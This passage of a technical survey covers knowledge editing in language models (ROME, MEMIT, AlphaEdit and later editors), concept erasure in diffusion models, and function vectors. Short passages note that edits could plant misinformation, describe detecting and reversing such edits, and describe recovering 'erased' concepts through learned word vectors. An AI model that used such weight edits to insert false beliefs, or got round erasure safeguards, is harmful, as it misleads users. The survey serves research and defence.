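| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new statement, confined to one MLP layer. It taught GPT-J every new statement, but the model then got nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, avoided this damage but left the model able to state the new fact in one wording and not in another. Of the editors tested, only ROME avoided both failures.

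These scores are fairly easy to do well on, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Generated text is a harder test. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME-edited model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine and still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models holding 50 inserted facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from constrained fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference the automatic fluency measure had not detected.

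The method needs only a matrix with a suitable input, so it can also work outside MLPs. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied it to Mamba, which has no MLPs, by separately editing each of three matrices inside its blocks. Edits to all three gave high overall scores across a range of early and middle layers on 2,000 CounterFact records. For the gate and output matrices, performance on reworded prompts dropped after about layer 43. Park and Jo applied the same key-and-value method to masked diffusion models.

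### Finding an edit again

Someone else can find a ROME edit because it adds one concentrated pattern to a matrix. This matters if the editor was trying to plant misinformation. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover and undo edits without the original weights or any hint about which fact had changed.

To recover the inserted answer, they trained one layer of the model on 600 edited matrices to output that answer from the matrix alone. The trained model was right for 99% of new edits in GPT-2 XL and 91% in the more recent Qwen2.5. To undo an edit, they split the matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by strength and removed the strongest. In GPT-2 XL, removing one piece restored the original answer in 87% of cases, and removing eleven restored it in 94%. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the edit was spread over several pieces, and the method restored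 the original answer in at most 80% and 63% of cases, respectively. Trying to reverse an edit can therefore remove the inserted answer without restoring the original one.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its performance soon declines when it is used repeatedly. On GPT-J, its scores had begun to fall by 32 edits. MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, differs from ROME in two ways.

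It drops the requirement that new pairs be exact, and adds their squared error to that of the old pairs instead. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of all the new facts and $M_1$ their values, and let $W_0$ be the matrix before editing. The best change to it is then

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1} \qquad \text{with} \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

$R$ corresponds to the gap $v_* - Wk_*$ in ROME, with one column per fact. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number the researcher chooses, typically 15,000. A larger number gives the old memories more weight. This formula can fit thousands of facts in a single calculation, trading off accuracy among them. With only a few edits, ROME still worked better when prompts were reworded, probably because it requires an exact match.

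MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. Tracing had linked layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J to factual recall, and every MLP adds its output to the same running sum, so no single layer has to supply the whole change. For each fact, the researcher first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, then edits layer 3, aiming to supply a sixth of the difference. The researcher runs the model again, measures what is still missing, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, continuing until layer 8 supplies whatever remains. Measuring again is necessary because editing one layer changes the keys that reach the next.

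With 10,000 zsRE facts inserted into GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% on efficacy and 89.7% on rewordings. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, against 27.0% before editing. On 10,000 CounterFact edits the results, again in percent, were:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
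| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The scores in ROME's row come from a ruined model. A model that has lost the facts altogether will still be right about half the time when a test asks which of two answers is more likely. Fine-tuning scores fairly well here, but the model it produced wrote badly repetitive text. On the larger GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. MEMIT took more than seven hours to make the 10,000 edits to GPT-J, compared with about half an hour for fine-tuning. Some kinds of fact, including the sport an athlete plays, were hard for every method to edit.

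All of these models are now old and small, and their scores matter mostly as a benchmark for later editing methods. The scores also come from inserting many facts at once, though new facts rarely arrive together. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), gave MEMIT one fact at a time and found that the neighbourhood score fell steadily.

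### The same algebra in an image generator

The lab also applied this approach to diffusion models that draw pictures from text. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt, using two matrices to convert each word's vector into a form that the part of the model generating the image can use. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad et al., 2023) edits those two matrices. Rohit Gandikota and Bau were at Northeastern, with co-authors at the Technion and MIT.

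The method, UCE for short, takes a list $E$ of concepts to change and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. If $c$ is the vector for a piece of text and $v^*$ the output it should have from now on, the new matrix is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W^{old} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

This method is MEMIT's least-squares solution, except that the user specifies which memories to protect instead of relying on a statistical average. It takes less than a minute and needs no training.

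The choice of $v^*$ determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, the researcher gives the artist's name the output for "art". To tone down nudity, the researcher gives the word "nudity" the output of an empty prompt. Correcting a bias takes several rounds. If the model draws nearly all doctors as white men, the researcher shifts the output for "doctor" slightly towards the underrepresented groups, generates new pictures, counts how many show each group, and repeats until the proportions are within five percentage points of the target. The researcher then adds each corrected profession to the list of concepts to preserve, so that fixing the next one doesn't undo it.

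Erasing up to 100 artists from the image generator Stable Diffusion did little harm to other pictures. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images rose from 14.49 to 15.09. At 500 artists it rose to 72.40, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts. As with facts, there is a limit to how many pairs one matrix can hold.

The edit also does less than "erase" suggests, because it changes what the model draws in response to a name, while the rest of the network can still draw in the style. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) learned a new word vector from a few sample images and used it to recover concepts that UCE and similar methods were meant to erase. But UCE is still used as a benchmark. *PIU* (2026), a paper on making image models forget individual people's faces, calls it one of the strongest and most established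 editing methods for erasing concepts.

### Later editors

Most later work on editing language models keeps the keys and values and looks for a safer way to change the matrix. The best-known example is *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. *AlphaEdit* tries to avoid this trade-off by confining the edit to directions perpendicular to all the old keys, called a null space. If $K_0$ holds the old keys and $P$ is the matrix that projects onto those directions, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ for any change $\Delta$, so every old key returns the same output as before.

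In the two-number memory, preserving (0,1) leaves one free direction, which the edit to (1,0) fits into, but preserving (1,1) as well leaves none. A real model's keys spread over almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the old keys barely use it. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 67.9% on neighbours, while MEMIT had fallen to 65.7% and 51.6%.

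Those scores are reproducible, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the outputs for old keys changed in Llama 3. The changes grew with the number of edits and were often larger than MEMIT's. It traces them to the directions that are only nearly free. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, matched the original scores at 2,000 edits on three models. At 5,000 edits, efficacy in all four models they tested was just under 50%, which is chance level. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which they couldn't explain, so the exact number of edits at which AlphaEdit breaks down is uncertain. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. They suspect it failed on Gemma 2 because a step after the MLP rescales the MLP's output, including the edit.

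*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these editors into one equation. It adds the squared error on new pairs, weighted by $\lambda_1$, to the squared error on old pairs, weighted by $\lambda_2$. Finite weights give MEMIT. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the new pairs are fit exactly, as in ROME. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the old pairs are preserved exactly, as in AlphaEdit.

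They then asked why facts added one by one do more damage than the same facts added together, and showed that they needn't. Their update for a new pair $(k, v)$ can be written as

$$W_{new} = W + \lambda_1 (v - Wk)\,k^T A^{-1}$$

where $A$ is a running total of $kk^T$ over the old keys and every edit so far, each with its weight. This looks much like ROME's formula, but the record of what to protect now grows with each edit. For a single layer, the result is identical to inserting all the facts at once. Under their assumptions, the size of the weights then stays below a fixed limit however many edits follow. With editors that ignore earlier edits, it can grow in proportion to their number.

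After 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, Qwen3-8B gave the new fact as its top answer for 91.3% of the edits, but for only 49.0% when the prompts were reworded. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. The score for keeping the original answers to other prompts was low throughout, at 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000, so the method has preserved the model's general abilities better than it has limited each edit to the intended fact.

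## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

In 2022 the lab treated ROME's success as evidence about where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers, and edits to one of those layers had worked. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and their success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found for MLPs. Edits at other tokens either failed on reworded prompts or also changed the model's answers about other subjects. Editing attention in the late layers instead of MLPs only taught the model to repeat the new sentence.

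This argument combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that tracing finds states that matter to the answer. The tracing experiments support this without relying on editing, and so does the lab's later version, which swaps names instead of adding noise. The second is that a small change to the weights can alter one fact and little else, which editing benchmarks test directly. The third is that a fact has a location, and that an edit works because it changes that location. Most of the dispute is about this third claim.

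The lab had already conjectured in the 2022 paper that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable. If that is right, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that layer 18 can hold the fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

### Matching tracing to editing, fact by fact

The 2022 comparison used averages over many facts, but individual facts differ. In GPT-J, tracing places many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6 than for facts that trace elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

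They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and in separate runs at eight other layers between the first and the last. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability an edit achieves:

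$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{\text{edited}}[o_*] - \mathbb{P}[o_*]}{1 - \mathbb{P}[o_*]}$$

An edit that lifts "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that traced strongly to that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of which layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

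These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because nearly every edit succeeded. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The failures at the last layer probably account for most of the effect of layer. Reworded prompts are a fairer test. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation there, yet tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

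The two procedures may have disagreed because they are too different. Tracing restores a true answer after the input is damaged, while ROME inserts a false answer on a clean input. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. The last closely copies the tracing set-up by training the model to give the true answer even when noise corrupts the subject. The table shows the share of variation in rewrite scores that each set of predictors explained.

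| Editing task | Editor | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert the answer the model gives under noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Give the true answer despite noise | ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| Give the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

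The 3.2 points in the bottom row were the largest gain in any combination Hase and colleagues tried. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose a layer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average.

### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

One possible explanation is that all the layers add to the same running sum. Imagine that layers 5 to 10 each push the prediction towards "Seattle" by one unit, for a total of six. An edit that makes layer 15 push towards "Paris" by ten units will change the answer, and so might an edit at layer 3. In both cases, layers 5 to 10 still do exactly what they did before. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

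They also saw a problem with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so where a fact enters the network should matter. Both teams cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Sumu Zhao and others, Meng and colleagues for its finding that layers can change places with little effect, and Hase and colleagues for its finding that arbitrary swaps do damage. Both could be right if only nearby layers are interchangeable, but that would leave ROME's success over almost the full depth of GPT-J unexplained.

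On this account, tracing shows where information about the answer passes during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can redirect the output. Because the two methods measure different things, a mismatch between them doesn't refute the tracing result, and a match doesn't confirm it. The lab had presented the match as confirmation.

### Would a random location do as well?

A successful edit at a suspected location is evidence that the fact is stored there only if the same edit fails elsewhere. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran this comparison for a different behaviour, answering truthfully. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

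Wang and Veitch began by repeating a known method for making a model's answers more truthful. The method trains a probe on each attention head, selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. It worked far less well on random sets of 16 heads, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

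But the method computes its vectors from the same activations it uses to select the heads, so a head that separates true from false poorly also gets a poor vector. To remove this bias, Wang and Veitch directly trained interventions at only the chosen heads to make the model prefer true answers to false ones. Random sets of 16 heads then often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training all the heads together. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full result, and none of those five had scored well with the probe.

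The same objection applies to ROME, because it also finds its new value by a search. The search shows that some vector at layer 18 makes the model answer "Paris", but a capable search may find such a vector even in places the model doesn't normally use. Wang and Veitch's experiment is a strong warning against inferring where something is stored from a successful edit, though they edited truthfulness, a broad disposition rather than a single fact, and they edited attention heads, not MLPs. For single facts, the high rewrite score at nearly every layer of GPT-J is better evidence.

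That leaves little support for the idea that a fact has one location. The lab's 2022 hypothesis is compatible with that, since it spread recall over several MLP layers. But the editing results undermine the further inference that a fact was stored in the layer where an edit succeeds.

### What happens to related facts

If everything a model can say about the Space Needle's location drew on one stored fact, editing that fact to place the building in Paris should also change the state, country and local language the model gives for it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether edits have such effects. It includes 2,000 facts recently added to the public database Wikidata, 1,000 false statements about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones.

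One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Some follow-up questions test facts that should change as a result. Prince should now be Carminowe's sibling, and Carminowe's profession should be among those of Prince's siblings. Carminowe should also be named as a sibling when the question calls Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records" or "Prince Roger Nelson". Other questions test facts that should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is and that Tyka Nelson is his sister. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

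ROME, MEMIT and a third editor, MEND, had average accuracies between 38% and 66% across the models. They scored at least 86.8% on alternative names in every setting, but did much worse on logical consequences, particularly for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about other properties of the same subject, though it had answered all of them correctly before. ROME's design makes this unsurprising, because the key at the end of "Space Needle" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "was designed by". The edit changes what the layer returns for that key, whichever question follows. CounterFact checks similar subjects but not other properties of the edited subject, so its neighbourhood score doesn't measure this damage.

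Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights alone and beginning the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The average score was more than 10 points higher than ROME's on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA-7B. A prompt has to supply the fact each time, so it doesn't replace a permanent edit. But the comparison shows that these models could often work out the consequences of a new fact, and that ROME's change to the weights didn't let them do so.

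In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave its original answer only 20.5% of the time. It said something like "unknown" in 45% of cases and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this wider damage. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two steps clockwise". The model's internal vectors came to form the same rings. When the team used ROME to move one entity, the rings became distorted and sometimes fell apart, and longer moves caused more distortion. They saw similar effects in Llama and Mamba models with the days of the week, which also form a ring. The explanation is still a hypothesis that rests mostly on a toy model, but it describes how one edit could damage facts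 that share a structure with the edited one.

Such tests are limited because a false fact often has no correct set of consequences. Nishi and colleagues ask what else should change in a model after an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 award for most valuable basketball player to Reggie Miller. It is unclear, for example, whether Miller should now have played for Chicago. Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using many real, recent facts and simple family or geographical relations.

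### Letting the model finish its answer

Editing benchmarks also make the basic task easier than it would be in use. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, while earlier work had led the researchers to expect about 96%.

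Most of the gap came from how researchers had been scoring the answers; the questions were only slightly harder than usual. Under a common practice called teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction. If the model gets the first word wrong, it still receives the right first word before predicting the second. The evaluator also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so any text the model would generate after that point isn't scored.

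The text an edited model generates after the answer is often bad. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. On Llama-3-8b, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when Yang and colleagues let the model stop by itself. Adding instructions to the prompt, as a real application would, raised the score to only 55.6%.

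The headline average somewhat understates how well the lab's methods performed, because two newer editors, GRACE and WISE, lowered it with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT scored 55.2%. Both trailed a form of fine-tuning that scored 61.1%, although fine-tuning had looked clearly inferior in 2022. On CounterFact, ROME still scored 87.7% on Llama-3-8b under the stricter scoring. So a single edit to a single fact usually works, though much less reliably than the original benchmarks suggested.

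### One edit after another

Keeping a model up to date with edits would mean making them continually. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits with ROME, each of three models answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. With MEMIT, the figure was at most 0.2%. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, but it damaged much of the models' other knowledge, leaving them with scores between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when all 1,000 facts were inserted in one batch, though no editing method reached 30% that way. In a smaller test with 100 facts in five batches, each new batch damaged the facts from earlier ones, and later batches were less successful even when first inserted.

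The cause appears to be growth in the weights. Liu and colleagues also tested editors that add earlier keys to what must be preserved but don't match the result of a single large batch. With these editors, the weights can in theory still grow with the logarithm of the number of edits. In one such run with MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, and both the editing scores and accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative collapsed at the same point. Trimming each edit after computing it delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

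*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests another recent editor, StableEdit, on sequences of up to two million edits. At half a million, StableEdit beat the earlier UltraEdit on every reported measure in three models. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts, and its examples from Llama-3-8B show both old and recent edits still in place after 20,000 had been made. This is some evidence that the best layer to edit varies by fact, as the layers found by tracing do. But HiEdit learns which layers to choose by making edits, so its success doesn't show where the facts were stored beforehand.

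Editing several facts about the same subject remains difficult. In ROME's terms, these edits require different values under nearly the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for such edits, but on Llama-3.1-8B the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. Other methods that handle long sequences of edits may therefore still do poorly when many facts about one person or company change.

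These newer experiments mostly use models with seven or eight billion weights, several times the size of GPT-2 XL but small compared with leading commercial systems. None of the studies reports a deployed product that keeps its facts current by editing weights. Meng and colleagues proposed ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not for keeping products up to date, and they warned against relying on an edited model as a source of facts.

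### Detecting and undoing an edit

Earlier methods for detecting edits needed a list of facts that might have changed. Youssef and colleagues built a detector that needs only the edited weights. For kinds of fact absent from its training, it identified the inserted answer in 99.7% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 87.5% of edits to Qwen2.5. The researchers think it succeeds because ROME gives the inserted answer an unnaturally high probability.

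Their method for undoing edits depends on how far the edit stands out from the rest of the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest rank-one piece of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit, where 1 means identical directions. In Llama 3 the figure was 0.20, so removing that piece alone did little to undo the edit. Qwen2.5 still gave the inserted answer to 24.5% of the prompts after the team removed 15 pieces.

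The successful reversals don't show where the model stored the original fact. ROME adds a matrix to the weights, and subtracting the same matrix would restore the old answer wherever the fact was stored. The reversals are therefore consistent with the old fact having survived underneath the new one, but they don't prove it. Reversal does offer a practical defence, but only to people who have the weights, because the method can't run on a model that returns only text.

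## What are function vectors, and how do they carry a task?

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a language model will usually answer "down". It picks up the task from the examples, with no mention of opposites in the prompt and no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model learned which words are opposites during training, but only the prompt shows that the task is to give one. Some activation must therefore carry that information to the token where the model produces its answer.

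Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first used a crude method to look for a model's representation of a task. They ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts, averaged the hidden states at the last token after layer 12, and added this average to the hidden state for a new prompt with one word and no examples. GPT-J then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained some information about the task, but a hidden state also contains everything else the model has computed so far, so the team wanted to isolate the task information.

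### Extracting the antonym vector

They searched the attention heads, since only these move information from the examples to the last token. For each task they took 100 prompts that the model completed correctly, each with ten example pairs and one new word. They recorded every head's output at the last token and averaged it over the prompts:

$$\bar{a}_{lj}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{lj}(p)$$

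Here $a_{lj}(p)$ is what head $j$ in layer $l$ adds to the hidden state at the last token of prompt $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mainly keeps what the antonym prompts have in common.

Next they shuffled the answers. A prompt such as "hot: small, big: cold, up:" contains the same words but no longer demonstrates opposites. They ran the model on shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output with its antonym average, and measured the head's indirect effect on the right answer $y$:

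$$\text{IE}_{lj}(\tilde{p}) = \mathbb{P}\big[\,y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_{lj} := \bar{a}_{lj}^{\,t}\,\big] - \mathbb{P}\big[\,y \mid \tilde{p}\,\big]$$

The tilde marks a shuffled prompt. This is activation patching again, except that the inserted activation is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't carry the answer to any one of them.

The team repeated the test with 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and ranked GPT-J's 448 heads by their average effect. Mostly the same heads ranked highest on every task. Even the strongest head alone raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points. The top ten are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, here "cold" and "small".

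The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' averages, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{lj}^{\,t}$$

To use it, a researcher adds $v_t$ to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, at a single layer. The team used the same ten heads for every task in GPT-J, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. Larger models needed more heads, up to 100 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Outputs from different layers can be added together at one layer because all heads write to the same running sum. When the team instead added each head's average at its own layer, the results were about the same on most tasks.

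### Shuffled, bare and ordinary prompts

Todd and colleagues tested five models, with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, on more than 40 tasks. They concentrated on six: giving antonyms, capitalizing words, naming capital cities, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals. The table shows the average percent accuracy on these six tasks with the vector added about a third of the way through the network.

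| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These scores count only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its in-context ability the vector reproduces. Including the other questions made little difference. Shuffled prompts are the easier test because they still show what kind of word the answer should be. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. In GPT-J, the vectors had almost no effect on a few tasks, including synonyms and naming an athlete's sport.

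The vector doesn't depend much on the format of the prompts it came from. When it was added to prompts in 20 other formats, GPT-J averaged 76.2% on shuffled examples and 40.0% without examples. It also worked in ordinary sentences. In five sentence templates, GPT-J produced the antonym 46% to 68% of the time with the antonym vector, compared with at most 2.7% without it. Given a sentence about looking up "marriage" in a dictionary, the altered model wrote that it means "divorce". The French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the word and then continue in French, even though the vector came from single-word examples. Results still varied with the wording of the sentence, and the past-tense vector worked 67.2% of the time in one template but 16.1% in another.

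Function vectors worked best when the team added them in the early and middle layers, and had almost no effect in the last third of the network. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the effect dropped sharply after layer 48 of 80. The vector apparently triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself, and that computation can't take place if too few layers remain.

### Could it be word arithmetic?

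A simpler explanation to rule out is that a function vector is just a fixed offset between word vectors. Mikolov and others described in 2013 how some relations between words correspond to such offsets. For example, adding the country-to-capital offset to the vector for "Italy" gives something close to the vector for "Rome", and adding the same offset to the vector for "France" gives something close to the vector for "Paris".

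Antonyms show why it can't be, because the relation runs both ways. A single offset $v$ would have to satisfy

$$w_{hot} + v = w_{cold} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{cold} + v = w_{hot}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. Requiring only an approximate match doesn't help, since any $v$ that moves "hot" closer to "cold" moves "cold" further from "hot". Yet one antonym function vector works in both directions. The same argument applies to any cyclic task. With a "next item" vector, GPT-J turned "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a".

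The team tested whether the vector just makes certain words more likely. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an internal vector, to see which words it promotes. For the capital-city vector, these include "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". For the antonym vector, they include "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but aren't answers to anything in particular. The team then built substitute vectors that promoted the same top 100 words equally strongly. For antonyms, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the substitute.

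A substitute that matched all 50,000 words recovered 39.6%, most of the original effect. This is less of a problem for Todd and colleagues than it seems, because matching 50,000 probabilities leaves little freedom in choosing a much shorter vector. For capitals, even the full match reached only 29.0%, while the real vector reached 83.2%. The real vector also favours the right answer for each question. When GPT-J processed "South Africa", the capital-city vector raised the log probability of the first piece of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3. This result and the failure in late layers are strong evidence that the model has to compute something in response to the vector.

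### Adding and subtracting tasks

Although function vectors aren't word offsets, they can sometimes be combined in a similar way. Suppose the input is the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another is to name the first item's capital, and a third is to copy the last item. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector for each and combined them to make a fourth task, naming the last item's capital:

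$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

They compared the model's accuracy using this composed vector with its accuracy using a vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task, and with its accuracy when given ten such examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentages for three of the eight tasks, this time counting all questions.

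| Task, applied to the last item | Model | Ten examples | Direct vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | GPT-J | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Antonym | Llama 2 (70B) | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| Capital city | GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capital city | Llama 2 (13B) | 86 | 73 | 37 |
| Capital city | Llama 2 (70B) | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| French translation | GPT-J | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| French translation | Llama 2 (70B) | 84 | 13 | 17 |

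The composed capital-city vector worked better than ten real examples in the smallest and largest of these models but did badly in the middle one. Composition worked poorly for translation in all three. The team suggests that composition works when choosing an item and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. That would fit the successes, but it doesn't predict which tasks will fail.

### Task vectors

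Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently reached a similar result in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They took the whole hidden state at the prompt's last token, usually an arrow after the new word, and inserted it into a prompt without examples. This method resembles the crude test that Todd and colleagues started with, and it does not require finding the right attention heads.

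Todd and colleagues compared their function vector with their own layer average on GPT-J. On shuffled prompts, the function vector reached 90.8% accuracy and the layer average 79.5%. The gap was much wider without examples, at 57.5% and 9.5%. This suggests that selecting heads removes a good deal of interference, though it isn't a direct test of Hendel's procedure, which used different models and tasks.

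Both groups found that a single vector can replace a set of examples, though how well it does so depends on the standard. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed only if the model performs better with it than without examples, and nearly as well as with them. On the six main tasks, Llama 2's function vectors roughly meet this standard on average, but GPT-J's don't. How such a vector forms is also unsettled. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

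### Are these the heads that matter?

Adding a vector shows that it can trigger a task, but the model might normally rely on something else. The main alternative explanation was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Literal copying can't produce "down" in the antonym prompt, where the word never appears, but the paper proposed that these heads also do something more general.

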